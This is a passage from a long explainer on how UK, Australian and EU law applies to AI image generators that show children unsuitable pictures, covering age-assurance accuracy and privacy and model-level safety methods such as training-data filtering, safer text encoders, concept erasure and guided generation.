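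The law is only slightly clearer for sexual pictures. Under the Act, content is pornographic if it is reasonable to assume that it was produced solely or mainly for sexual arousal. The lingerie pictures that Adobe's school software gave a fourth grader probably don't meet that definition, because neither the girl nor Adobe had that purpose.

Ofcom's condition for staying outside the Act, that a service "cannot generate pornographic content", is also hard to apply to general-purpose generators. Few providers could prove that no prompt would produce pornography. If the mere possibility were enough, nearly every generator would need age checks. But the duty is to stop children from "normally" seeing pornography, which leaves some room for rare accidents, so a well-filtered service probably faces less legal risk than Ofcom's condition suggests.

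### What Britain's 2026 legislation adds

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers close part of this gap. They can extend the Online Safety Act to "AI services", meaning internet services that can produce AI-generated content, according to a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026). The power covers illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit or assist certain serious crimes.

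On 8 December 2026, the government opened a consultation on how to use this power. It covers image, video and audio generators, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), an announcement from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Providers covered by the new rules would have to assess how likely their service is to produce illegal content and reduce that likelihood. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year.

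The new duties would still not cover the picture of the Battle of Hastings or the lingerie pictures of an invented woman, because these images are lawful. The duties would apply if Paintjar turned a 13-year-old's school portrait into a nude, because that image would be illegal. The proposals would therefore do much more to protect children shown in images than children who see them by accident.

There is a reasonable case for starting with illegal content, since criminal law already defines it and providers don't have to decide what suits a nine-year-old. But the Online Safety Act also defines lawful content that is harmful to children, and social networks already have to apply that definition. Extending it to private generators would be fairly simple, but the new power doesn't seem to allow that, so ministers would need another power.

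Ministers have a different power under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, which became law on the same day. Osborne Clarke explains that it lets the government require specified internet services to restrict children's access to the whole service or to particular features. A consultation that ended in May asked about minimum ages, limits on features and time limits for AI chatbots. Ministers could perhaps use this power to keep younger children from using image generation. That would prevent the 13-year-old from being shown mutilated bodies, but it would also block every suitable picture and give the provider no reason to improve the model.

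The Crime and Policing Act also creates offences for tools made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images. For fake intimate images, the definition of a tool includes "information in electronic form", which seems broad enough to cover an adapter. A general-purpose generator that somebody misuses would not normally count, since nobody made or adapted it for that purpose.

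Sources differ on whether possessing a nudification tool is a crime. Osborne Clarke lists possession as an offence, but the government's summary, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, lists only making, adapting, supplying and offering to supply. The difference matters for a 15-year-old who downloads such a tool but never uses it.

The Act requires social networks and similar services to remove a posted fake nude within 48 hours of a report. This could help a student whose picture is circulating at school, but it does nothing about a picture that stays in a private account.

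### When Australia treats a generator as "high impact"

Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes cover pictures that a generator returns privately. One of their aims is to protect children from "accidental and unsolicited exposure", according to eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes*. Industry associations drafted the nine codes, and eSafety registered them, which made them enforceable. Most stand-alone generators fall under the code for designated internet services, which took effect on 9 March 2026. It applies to the same broad group of websites and apps as the draft privacy code.

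That code, eSafety's *Schedule 6- Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), has special rules for "high impact" generative AI services. A service is high impact if people can use it to make restricted material and its safeguards don't reduce that risk to an "immaterial" level. Restricted material means pornography, other highly explicit sexual images, self-harm material, high-impact violence and instructions for violence.

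eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025) describes a risk as immaterial if its consequences are likely to be insignificant or it is very unlikely to happen. The regulator considers the consequences almost always significant when an AI service can produce such material, so whether the risk is immaterial usually depends on its likelihood. Providers must assess the service as users receive it. This means a good image filter can offset the risk from the underlying model, while an unsafe adapter can raise an app's assessed risk even if the model is safe.

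eSafety gives no numerical threshold, and the choice of what to count makes an enormous difference. If one image in 10,000 contained restricted material, the risk from any single image would be tiny. But if Paintjar made 100,000 images a day, it would produce about ten restricted images daily. The guidance refers to the likelihood "of this occurring on the service", which suggests that the daily total matters. Read that way, almost every large generator would be high impact. eSafety itself acknowledges that even general-purpose services that prohibit such material typically carry some risk that people will get around the safeguards.

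For general-purpose models, eSafety's guidance recommends checking the training data, prompts and outputs with classifiers and with matching tools, which compare files with known images. eSafety considers protection at all three stages the most effective. When a child types a harmless prompt, the prompt classifier has nothing to detect, so the provider has to rely on the safeguards for the training data and outputs.

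eSafety also names material that appears "inadvertently without explicit prompting" as one of three kinds of risk, alongside deliberate requests and systems built to make harmful material. Paintjar would therefore be unwise to test only prompts from people who are trying to get pornography. It should also try ordinary requests for battles, beaches and book covers.

A small company that licenses its model from someone else often can't inspect the training data. The code allows for this, but the company must use any other available measures. The model's supplier has few duties because the code treats services that provide models to businesses as low risk. Most of the responsibility therefore falls on the company that offers the finished product to children.

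### When Australian age checks are due

A high-impact service must assess how likely Australian children are to generate each type of restricted material. Its duties depend on the result.

| Risk that children will generate the material | Does the provider have to check ages? |
|---|---|
| High, or the service exists mainly to make this material | Yes, where technically feasible and reasonably practicable |
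| Moderate | Only if it doesn't choose the alternative of safeguards and regular testing |
| Low | No |

A service can have a different risk level for each type of material. If Paintjar had excellent filters for nudity but weak ones for gore, its risk might be low for pornography and moderate for violence. It could then avoid age checks for violence by blocking restricted images, testing its models regularly and promptly fixing any problems. Under the code, these fixes should reduce "unintentional use" as well as misuse. This comes close to a duty to test for accidental exposure, though the code doesn't specify test prompts or an acceptable failure rate.

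When a service needs age checks, eSafety expects it to do them at the entrance if it exists mainly for restricted material. A general-purpose service can limit them to the risky part if its design reasonably keeps children away from that material. In either case, a typed birth date alone is never enough. For example, xAI could put an age check on Grok's "spicy" option and leave the rest open, provided that the ordinary mode has good safeguards.

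High-risk services must also consider the risks before they make certain changes. For example, if letting users load adapters was likely to make restricted images much more common, Paintjar would first have to look for features and settings that could reduce the risk. Moderate- and high-risk services must let users report restricted images that appear to break the service's rules, and must report on their own compliance if eSafety asks. The first compliance reports aren't due before March 2027, so it may be some time before the regulator has systematic information about what providers are doing.

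Under Australia's classification system, detail and realism raise an image's impact, so the photorealistic battle scene could count as high-impact violence, though a cartoon version probably wouldn't. The code protects children only from images that the system would rate adults-only. It doesn't cover a picture that would suit a film for viewers aged 15 and over, even if an eight-year-old sees it. The lingerie pictures from Adobe's school software probably wouldn't be covered either.

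eSafety focuses on systemic failures, so a single bad picture is unlikely to lead to a penalty. If it finds that a company has broken the code, it can direct the company to comply. A court can impose a fine if the company ignores that direction. The guidance puts the maximum for an individual at 30,000 penalty units of A$330 each, and a company can face five times as much:

30,000 × A$330 × 5 = A$49.5 million

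### Model-sharing sites and nudification tools in Australia

The Australian code places light duties on sites where users share models. Such a site doesn't have to assess the risk that children will generate restricted material. Its main duties are to tell customers to obey Australian content law and to take proportionate action against those who break the site's rules.

The code also excludes these sites from the high-impact group even if visitors can run the models there. This seems a mistake, because such a site can check its pictures as well as Paintjar can. Sites that are mainly social networks may still need age checks, because the separate social media code requires them on services that allow pornography, self-harm material or high-impact violence.

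A different set of rules covers illegal material. eSafety's (2024) fact sheet on Australia's standard for designated internet services lists pornography generators and some nudification apps as examples of high-impact services. eSafety wrote this standard itself and can ask a court to penalize a company that breaks it, without first directing the company to comply.

The Australian Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Act in November 2026 (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). According to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*, eSafety can already use the Act to issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites "predominantly designed or used" to make fake nudes. Because the test covers use as well as design, a company can't escape it by advertising its nudification tool as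 a fashion app. But a general-purpose generator that makes fake nudes only occasionally would probably not qualify, even if the total number was large.

The Act's wider duty of care could do more for children who type harmless prompts. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* reports that the duty covers providers of AI chatbots and includes specific obligations to protect under-18s from harmful material. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's May 2026 paper, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia*, listed image generators among the services the government planned to cover. According to *Digital duty of care*, a summary by the law firm Mallesons, the September draft would have required providers to ensure a "safe online environment" as far as "reasonably practicable".

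How much the duty of care helps depends on how the Act defines material that is harmful to children. *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee, 2026) covers this definition, among other subjects. If the definition includes pictures below an adults-only rating, the duty could fill the largest gap in the codes.

### Why the EU's platform rules miss private generators

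Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can access to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" for minors' privacy, safety and security. This duty is broad enough to cover lawful pictures that are unsuitable for children. However, the law defines an online platform as a service that stores information and spreads it to the public at its users' request, so Article 28 doesn't apply if Paintjar only sends each picture back to the person who asked for it.

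If Paintjar had a public gallery, it would probably count as an online platform, unless the gallery was only a minor feature. But the law exempts most businesses that have fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Many small image apps could therefore avoid the duty whether or not they have a public gallery.

Where Article 28 applies, it may protect children better than the British Act does. Article 28 concerns minors' safety on the whole service, so it shouldn't matter whether another user could see a particular picture. A social network with a built-in image generator would struggle to argue that it doesn't have to protect children from pictures that only they can see.

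The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines advise platforms to assess the risks of built-in AI features before offering them to minors, and not to turn these features on automatically or push minors to use them. They also recommend private accounts by default and effective age verification for pornography. Platforms don't have to follow the guidelines, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies with Article 28 of the Digital Services Act. The maximum fine for breaching that article is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

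In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agree. This age limit would not have covered a stand-alone image generator. Both the Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree to any new EU law.

### What the AI Act bans

Two bans in the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 December 2026 and apply even if nobody shares the image. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), one covers AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent, and the other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material.

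The bans cover more than purpose-built nudification tools. A provider also breaks the law if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its system and it lacks reasonable safeguards to reliably prevent them. It must take foreseeable misuse into account and correct misuse that it sees or hears about.

These conditions can be met even if the user did not ask for a sexual image. If uploading a school portrait and typing "at the beach" regularly produced a nude, Paintjar could face a ban even though the request was harmless. A single such result among thousands of pictures would be much harder to call reproducible. Failures tend to cluster in a few prompts, so a provider that ignores a complaint about one of those prompts would be taking a serious legal risk.

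The bans do little to protect children from seeing other kinds of unsuitable pictures. They don't cover gore or nudes of invented adults. A sexualized bikini picture of a real classmate could be very distressing, but it probably falls outside the bans too if it shows no intimate parts or explicit activity. The bans do cover realistic sexual images of invented children, because the EU's definition of child sexual abuse material includes them.

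For customizable models, whether the rules apply depends largely on whether the system can produce the banned images "without requiring significant technical modification". Training a model on hundreds of new pictures probably is a significant modification. Loading someone else's adapter takes a few clicks, so regulators might reasonably decide that it isn't. The original model's developer could then have to prepare for adapters it has never seen.

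Organisations that use someone else's AI system break the bans only if they use it for the purpose of making the prohibited material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. A pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home would therefore face national criminal law or school discipline, not a fine under the AI Act.

A separate rule requires providers to mark generated images in a form that software can read. Systems on the EU market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The marks may help a school or social network recognize a fake, but they don't stop a child from seeing an unsuitable picture.

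### The laws compared

The table leaves out Australia's new duty of care. Its maximum penalties for Australia come from guidance that predates the November Act, which raised penalties for platforms that ignore removal notices.

| Law | Services covered | Images covered | Main duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act, sharing and search | Generators that let users share content or that search several websites | Illegal images, plus listed harmful ones if children are likely to use the service | Assess and reduce the risk | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
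| UK Online Safety Act, pornography | Generators that can make pornography | Pornography | Use highly effective age assurance | Same as above |
| UK proposal of December 2026 | AI services, with image generators under consideration | Illegal images only | Assess and reduce the risk | Same as above |
| UK Crime and Policing Act, tool offences | Tools that people make or adapt for the purpose | Child sexual abuse images and fake intimate images | Do not make, adapt or supply the tools | Criminal prosecution |
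| Australia's age-restricted code | Websites and apps, with lighter rules for model-sharing sites | Pornography, self-harm and high-impact violence, among others | Check ages or use safeguards, depending on risk | A$49.5 million, after a company ignores a direction |
| Australia's unlawful material standard | Websites and apps | Child sexual exploitation and other illegal material | Prohibit the material, with further duties for riskier services | A$49.5 million |
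| EU Digital Services Act, Article 28 | Online platforms that minors can access, except most small businesses | No fixed list | Take appropriate measures for minors' safety | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act bans | AI systems on the EU market | Intimate images of identifiable people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | Do not offer systems made for this, or systems that foreseeably do it without adequate safeguards | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small and medium-sized companies) |

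## How well can a service tell which users are children?

Age checks can separate most adults from young children, but face scans are unreliable for people within a few years of the age limit. Documents and bank records are more precise, though some teenagers have neither and others can borrow an adult's. Even a perfect age check would not by itself protect a 13-year-old who is allowed to use a general-purpose image generator.

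### What each method proves

Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) lists seven methods that can be highly effective at showing that someone is at least 18. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) considers a lower limit, in preparation for Britain's ban on social media for under-16s. The ban, due to start in March 2027, covers ten large platforms, not image generators, but the assessment is a good guide to what Ofcom might accept from a generator with the same age limit.

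Stanciuc (2026), in *UK social media ban*, reports that Ofcom accepted four methods for checking whether a user is at least 16. Ofcom dropped checks based on credit cards, mobile networks and email addresses, which can show only that someone is 18 or over.

| Method | What it shows | Accepted at 18? | Accepted at 16? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The age the user typed | No | No |
| Facial age estimation | How old the face looks | Yes | Yes, ideally with a second method |
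| Photo ID matching | The age on a document, and that the user looks like its owner | Yes | Yes |
| Bank check | The age in the bank's records | Yes | Yes |
| Digital identity service | The result of an earlier check | Yes | Yes |
| Credit card | Access to a card that only adults can hold | Yes | No |
| Mobile network check | That the network treats the phone's user as an adult | Yes | No |
| Email-based estimation | Whether the address has a history typical of an adult | Yes | No |
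| Parental confirmation | An adult's word | Not listed | No |
| Device or app store signal | The age that the device or store holds | Not listed | Not listed |
| Prediction from behaviour | Whether someone uses the service as a child would | Not listed | Only as a backstop |

Parents know their children's ages better than any software does, but a service can't easily tell whether the person confirming a child's age is a parent, an older friend or the child. Some parents also help their children get around age checks.

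Baker (2026), who works for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, questions why the list for age 16 leaves out signals from Apple, Google and Microsoft. Someone who has already proved their age to one of these companies could reuse the result without giving more data to each service. This is a good argument if the company checked the person's age, but Ofcom found that app stores mostly rely on ages that users type in, according to *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026), an article on a VPN news site.

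Ofcom judges every method by four criteria:

- **Technical accuracy:** how often it gets ages right in laboratory tests.
- **Robustness:** how well it works in real use, including when people try to cheat.
- **Reliability:** whether it gives consistent results based on trustworthy evidence.
- **Fairness:** whether it avoids bias against particular groups.

None of these has a numerical pass mark. The trade publication Biometric Update reported in *Start assessments now and consider age assurance robustness* that companies had asked for one, and that an Ofcom official said numerical thresholds might play a role over time. For now, a face scan with an error of several years can be part of a highly effective process if people close to the age limit have to pass a second check.

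### Predicting age from behaviour

ChatGPT relies partly on predicting a user's age. OpenAI says its software bases this prediction on the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it. Adults mistakenly placed in the teen version can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. The main advantage of this method is that most adults never have to prove their age.

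The main weakness of estimating age from account activity is that a new account has no history. A child might make dozens of images before the software has enough evidence to judge their age. Ofcom's answer is for services to apply their protections to everyone they haven't yet identified as an adult, even users who say they are over 18. This protects children with new accounts, but not those whom the software later mistakes for adults.

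The best independent evidence comes from social media. Ofcom asked four services that predict users' ages how many users they were treating as children, then compared their figures with its own estimates of how many children used each one. Some services' figures were consistently lower than Ofcom's. The comparison isn't exact, because Ofcom's estimates included people who weren't logged in, while the services mostly counted accounts. Ofcom still concluded that some services may have missed a significant proportion of their child users, and told them to add or switch to a stronger method unless they could prove that theirs worked.

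A chatbot may have better evidence of a user's age than a social network does, because children ask it about homework and school, although teachers and parents ask about those too. The ICO accepts age prediction as a way to find under-13s who have got past a robust age check, but not as a substitute for that check.

### How accurate are face scans?

The US standards institute NIST runs the largest public test of age estimation software. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the first results, from six algorithms run on about 11 million photos from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. Developers have since submitted many more algorithms. On one set of visa photos, the best average error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years in 2024.

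Photo quality noticeably affects the accuracy of age estimates. For people aged 18 to 24, Cognitec's algorithm was wrong by an average of 2.4 years on police mugshots and 3.1 years on border photos. The test doesn't cover disguises, make-up or pictures held up to the camera, so it measures technical accuracy but provides little evidence of robustness.

An average error doesn't show how many children would pass a check. Suppose that estimates form a bell curve around a person's true age, with a standard deviation of three years. About two-thirds of estimates would then be within three years of the truth, and the average error would be 2.4 years, the same as Cognitec's on mugshots. The chance that a person passes is:

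chance of passing = 1 − Φ((threshold − true age) / 3)

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For a 17-year-old and a threshold of 18, that value is one-third and the chance of passing is 37%.

A service can reduce this risk with a "challenge age", a threshold above the legal limit. Anyone who looks younger than the challenge age has to pass a second check, such as showing a document. The table shows the trade-off for a service with a legal limit of 18.

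| Threshold | 15-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds who pass | 21-year-olds sent to a second check | 30-year-olds sent to a second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 16% | 37% | 16% | Almost none |
| 21 | 2.3% | 9.1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 91% | 4.8% |

Some services that estimate age from face scans set a challenge age above 18 and require a second check from anyone who appears younger than that. A challenge age of 25 keeps out nearly all 17-year-olds, but 91% of 21-year-olds then need the second check. In Ofcom's sample of 32 services, just under two-thirds of those that used face scans had a challenge age, most often 21.

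Real software does worse than this example at the higher threshold. NIST measures the share of people of a given age whose estimate reaches the threshold. In May 2026, the best algorithm wrongly passed 1.7% of minors at a threshold of 25, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The best result in late 2024 was 2.4%, according to its *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. Real software probably does worse than the example because its errors include more large overestimates than a bell curve does. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that average error is a poor measure for age checks because it doesn't show how common such overestimates are.

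Repeated attempts also help children pass. If a 17-year-old could try three times at a threshold of 18, and the errors were independent, the chance of passing at least once would be 75%. The true figure would be lower because software tends to make similar errors about the same face, but a limit on retries is still worthwhile.

Without a challenge age, children can get past face scans, as seems to have happened on dating apps. All four dating services in Ofcom's sample used face scans, and several had no challenge age in late 2025. In December, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds who used the internet visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May, before the new duties took effect. The surveys included fewer than 200 teenagers each, and a visit doesn't prove that someone passed the check. But visitors spent an average of one to four hours on each app that month,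 which suggests that some got in.

### Does accuracy differ by sex and skin tone?

Hanaoka and colleagues found that accuracy depends strongly on the algorithm, the image quality, and the person's sex, age and region of birth, and that no algorithm was best for everyone. Their photos came without information on ethnicity, so they used country of birth as a rough substitute.

The newest algorithms still have different error rates for men and women. In the May 2026 results, one from Onfido wrongly classified 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men as too young. Both figures were among the lowest NIST had recorded. Biometric Update also reports that differences between groups are shrinking. For example, Innovatrics reduced its average error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years.

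There is little evidence from services already in use on how accuracy varies with skin tone. Only two services gave Ofcom accuracy figures broken down by features such as skin tone, sex and age. Services that found differences generally described them as modest. Several others relied on their supplier's tests without knowing whose faces the supplier had used. If software overestimates ages in one group, more children from that group will get the adult version.

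Australia's government-funded Age Assurance Technology Trial, which reported in 2025, looked at a wider range of methods. It assessed more than 60 products from 48 companies, partly by testing them on school pupils. It concluded that age checks can be private and effective, but that no single method suits every service. It also found face scans less accurate for some groups, including non-white people. The broadcaster ABC reported early results in which face scans came within 18 months of a pupil's true age 85% of the time. That is much better than the three-year spread assumed above, but the error was larger for about one pupil in seven.

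### How many children get past the checks?

British children now face many more age checks. The 32 services in Ofcom's sample completed over 69 million checks between July and December 2025, compared with 3 million in the previous six months. Ofcom also surveyed children aged 8 to 17 who had a social media profile. Among those who remembered an age check, the share who had faced one stronger than typing in a birth date rose from 25% in July 2025 to 43% in January 2026.

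Few children admit to getting around age checks. In another Ofcom survey, 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get around the stronger checks, and 5% said they had done so in the past year. Ofcom acknowledges that some may have been reluctant to tell a researcher. The 5% also seems to be a share of all respondents, including those who never encountered such a check, so the rate among those who did is probably higher.

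The figures are similar for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country. A quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds had used one in the six months before March 2026, but only 5% had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. The number of people using VPN apps daily in Britain rose from 1.2 million to 2.2 million after the checks began, though the data don't show how many were children. A VPN gets around age checks only when a service applies them in just some countries, so a generator that applied the same checks worldwide would avoid this problem.

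Children can also get past age checks by using an adult's account, asking an older sibling to complete the check or submitting a fake driving licence. Face scans on Reddit and Discord reportedly accepted pictures of a video game character. Liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, makes this harder. Of the 29 services in Ofcom's sample that used face scans, at least 25 had it.

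The easiest way for children to get around an age check may be to use a site without one. Ofcom installed tracking software on the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 and monitored each child's use for 28 days. It found that 8% visited a pornography site. Half of these children visited only sites with age checks, and 87% of all visits lasted less than 30 seconds, so the checks probably turned many children away. But the other half also found sites without checks, often through a search engine.

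Similarly, if the image generators with the best filters shut teenagers out, some teenagers will probably move to small websites with weak filters or download models that have none.

### Can a check protect privacy?

The most serious objection to age checks is that they create collections of sensitive data that can be stolen. In October 2025 Discord said that about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed through a customer service contractor, which had used the photos to review appeals about age. Inaccurate face scans increase this risk because any adult the software mistakes for a minor may have to send in an ID.

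Another objection is that age checks can exclude people. About 150,000 British 16- and 17-year-olds have neither a passport nor a driving licence, and Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks* says they will probably have to get some form of photo ID. Bank checks are only a partial solution, since about 10% of this age group have no bank account. Some services add to the problem by offering only one method or no way to appeal.

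The third objection is the loss of anonymity. People may not want any company to be able to link their names to the pictures they make. In an Ofcom survey, some former users of online pornography said they wouldn't return because of concerns about proving their age. Of these, 76% didn't want to share personal information with such sites.

Defenders of age checks reply that a service only needs to know whether a user is old enough. In a bank check, for example, the bank confirms that the user is over 18 without sharing the date of birth, according to Biometric Update's *Ofcom publishes highly anticipated age assurance statement*. Two social media services told Ofcom that they process face scans entirely on the user's device, so no picture reaches a server. Others delete the data within hours or days.

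These measures greatly reduce what the service learns, but the company that checks the age may still know who the user is and which service asked. Cryptography can hide which service asked. A trusted organisation checks a document once and puts a signed "over 18" credential on the user's phone. The phone can then use a calculation called a zero-knowledge proof to show that the credential is valid without revealing it. The service learns only that the user is over 18, and the organisation doesn't learn where the person used the proof.

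This approach protects anonymity well but only partly addresses data leaks, since somebody still has to check the document at the start. It doesn't help people without documents, and a parent can still hand an unlocked phone to a child. Reusable checks have also been unpopular so far. Digital identity services, some of which offer them, made up only 2% of completed checks on the pornography sites in Ofcom's sample. One site removed the option after a week because users found the process too long and gave up.

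Cost is a weaker objection for most companies. The median price was about 6p per check, so checking a million users would cost Paintjar around £60,000. A large company could afford that, but a hobbyist who runs a free website might struggle to.

### Why an age check doesn't protect the children it lets in

Paintjar accepts users from the age of 13. Suppose it could identify every user's age perfectly. A 13-year-old who typed "a girl at the beach" would still get a picture from the same model, with the same chance that it was unsuitable. The check would help only if Paintjar then did something different for children, such as applying a stricter image filter:

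share of unsuitable images prevented = share of children identified × share that the child settings remove

Even an accurate age check has no effect if the child settings remove nothing. Ofcom found that about eight in ten British children use AI chatbots, so this is the usual situation for general-purpose tools.

Evidence from social media suggests that age checks alone may not be enough to protect children. In spring 2025, before the new duties took effect, 70% of 11- to 17-year-olds told Ofcom they had seen harmful content online in the past four weeks. That winter, after tens of millions of age checks, the figure was 73%. The surveys can't show what would have happened without the checks, and some services did improve. Most social media services use age checks to adjust what children see rather than to keep them out, so the result also depends on how well the services find and remove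 harmful material. Ofcom says services need to know which users are children, but that this has to work together with those other measures.

Misjudging an adult's age does much less harm on a general-purpose generator than on a pornography site. A pornography site that mistakes a 21-year-old for a child shuts them out completely. Paintjar could give the same person the child settings, which would still let them draw castles and cartoons, and ask for proof of age only if they wanted more. It could therefore set its age threshold at 25, or treat everyone as a child by default, without driving away most of its adult users.

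## What do tests of model-level mitigations show?

One way for Paintjar to give children stricter settings is to change the model itself. Methods for doing this can greatly reduce unsafe images from prompts that invite them, but they often lower picture quality somewhat. Very few studies have measured whether these methods also prevent unsafe images when a child types a harmless prompt. The best evidence that they do is for steering the picture during generation, but it comes from a model released in 2022.

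Most tests measure both unsafe output and image quality. For unsafe output, researchers often use I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected for *Safe Latent Diffusion* from a website of user-made images. Only 1.5% of the prompts contain toxic wording, but all of them came from searches for unsafe terms, so they aren't typical harmless requests. For quality, researchers usually use captions of everyday photos as prompts. A lower FID score means a batch of generated images is more like real photos, and a higher CLIP score means an image better matches its prompt.

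### Filtering the training data

The earliest point to intervene is before training, when a developer can discard images that a classifier flags as unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues found that this reduced unsafe output from adversarial prompts but did not eliminate it, and made no visible difference to images from harmless prompts. Image quality was almost unchanged, with an FID of 28.1 for the model trained without flagged images and 27.9 for the one trained on the original collection. The benefit was clearest for nudity and sexual content. Hate and self-harm content barely decreased, perhaps because it depends more on context than on the appearance of any single object.

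Some child safety organisations want developers to go further and remove pictures of children from any training set that includes adult sexual content, hoping that a model then can't combine the two. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, using pictures of a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. They trained models from scratch on two public photo collections, with and without filtering, and had people judge whether the generated images showed a child with glasses.

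The first difficulty was identifying which pictures contained children. The researchers compared more than 20 automated methods. The best one detected 93.9% of the pictures with children, which would leave millions undetected in a collection of billions. It also flagged 35% of the pictures without children, and nearly two-thirds of the pictures it flagged had no child in them.

Filtering made the target only slightly harder to produce. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods offer limited protection if a company keeps its model's weights private, and none if anyone can download and retrain the model. The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. The test used glasses as a stand-in for the material the filter is meant to prevent, and the results may not apply to that material. The models were also much smaller than commercial ones.

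The filtered models also became worse at drawing harmless pictures. They had trouble with playgrounds, and the children they drew looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models, so they would be poor at depicting the users of a children's drawing app.

### A safer text encoder

The next step in the chain is the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers. *ShieldCLIP* expresses the aim roughly like this:

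new encoder(unsafe text) ≈ original encoder(cleaned-up text)

The new encoder should give about the same numbers for "a bloodied knight on a horse" as the old one did for "a knight on a horse". Methods differ in how they choose the safe target. Safe-CLIP uses rewritten captions, while *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) moves each unsafe prompt to a safe one that is already nearby. The two are about equally safe, and *SafeR-CLIP* has a slightly better CLIP score on ordinary prompts. With Safe-CLIP, 16.1% of the images from I2P prompts still counted as unsafe.

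Like *SafeText*, these methods are designed to leave harmless prompts almost unchanged. *SPQR* points out that associations in the training data can cause even these prompts to produce unsafe pictures. The methods would probably have let the request for Pippi Longstocking's stockings through.

*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found that safety methods can reduce image quality more than the usual measures, FID and CLIP score, suggest. It used a more demanding test, TIFA, which checks whether a picture has the right objects, in the right number, with the right colours and positions. A safety method called DES improved FID from 17.23 to 16.23 and lowered the CLIP score only from 26.5 to 25.5. But it lowered the TIFA score from 76.3 to 71.6, with the biggest loss, 13%, on prompts about food. With another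 method, Adv-Unlearn, the TIFA score fell to 63.1. A child who asks for three yellow ducks might get two, or white ones, and the mistake would barely affect the FID or CLIP score.

Yousaf and colleagues traced the problem to embeddings that had crowded together. They measured the spread of harmless prompts as:

S = average of ‖z − z̄‖²

Here z is the embedding of one prompt and z̄ is the average embedding of all of them. DES reduced S to 80% of its original value and Adv-Unlearn to 72%, so the image model was less able to distinguish prompts with different meanings. A correlation across a few methods is weak evidence of a cause, but the researchers then added a penalty for crowding and another for changing which prompts were close neighbours. TIFA recovered to 75.4, while attempts to get unsafe images succeeded 1.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.6% for the original model. Much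 of the loss therefore seems avoidable if developers look for it.

Replacing the encoder isn't always possible. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built into the chatbot's own model, and Friedrich and colleagues note that some designs of this kind have no external encoder.

### Removing a concept from the weights

Concept erasure edits a trained model so that a chosen word no longer produces its usual picture. Developers typically adjust the weights until the model treats that word much like a neutral one.

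Erasing a single, well-defined concept from a model can work very well. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), a method called CeFlune raised the erasure score on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 14.2% to 96.8%, while the CLIP score fell only from 25.75 to 24.57. Another method, SAeUron, reached 100%, but its CLIP score fell to 14.07, meaning the model had also lost much of its ability to draw what people asked for.

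Even careful erasure can damage related concepts. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that models' accuracy on "wine glass" fell from over 90% to under 50% after several methods had erased "cup". Erasing nudity could plausibly make models worse at depicting swimming lessons, classical statues or anatomy diagrams, all of which a pupil might need for school.

Broad concepts are harder still, because a concept like violence covers everything from a playground shove to a massacre. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that earlier methods often gave very uneven results across the different kinds of violent, sexual and harassing content, which are broad categories that a child's account needs to limit.

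### Steering during generation

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the picture as it forms. Safe Latent Diffusion, the method that Schramowski and colleagues introduced in 2022, is now old but remains a standard comparison. It builds on the guidance formula that makes pictures follow their prompts, and adds a third noise estimate for a text that lists unwanted concepts such as violence, nudity and weapons:

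e = e₀ + w × (e_p − e₀ − γ)

γ = μ × (e_S − e₀)

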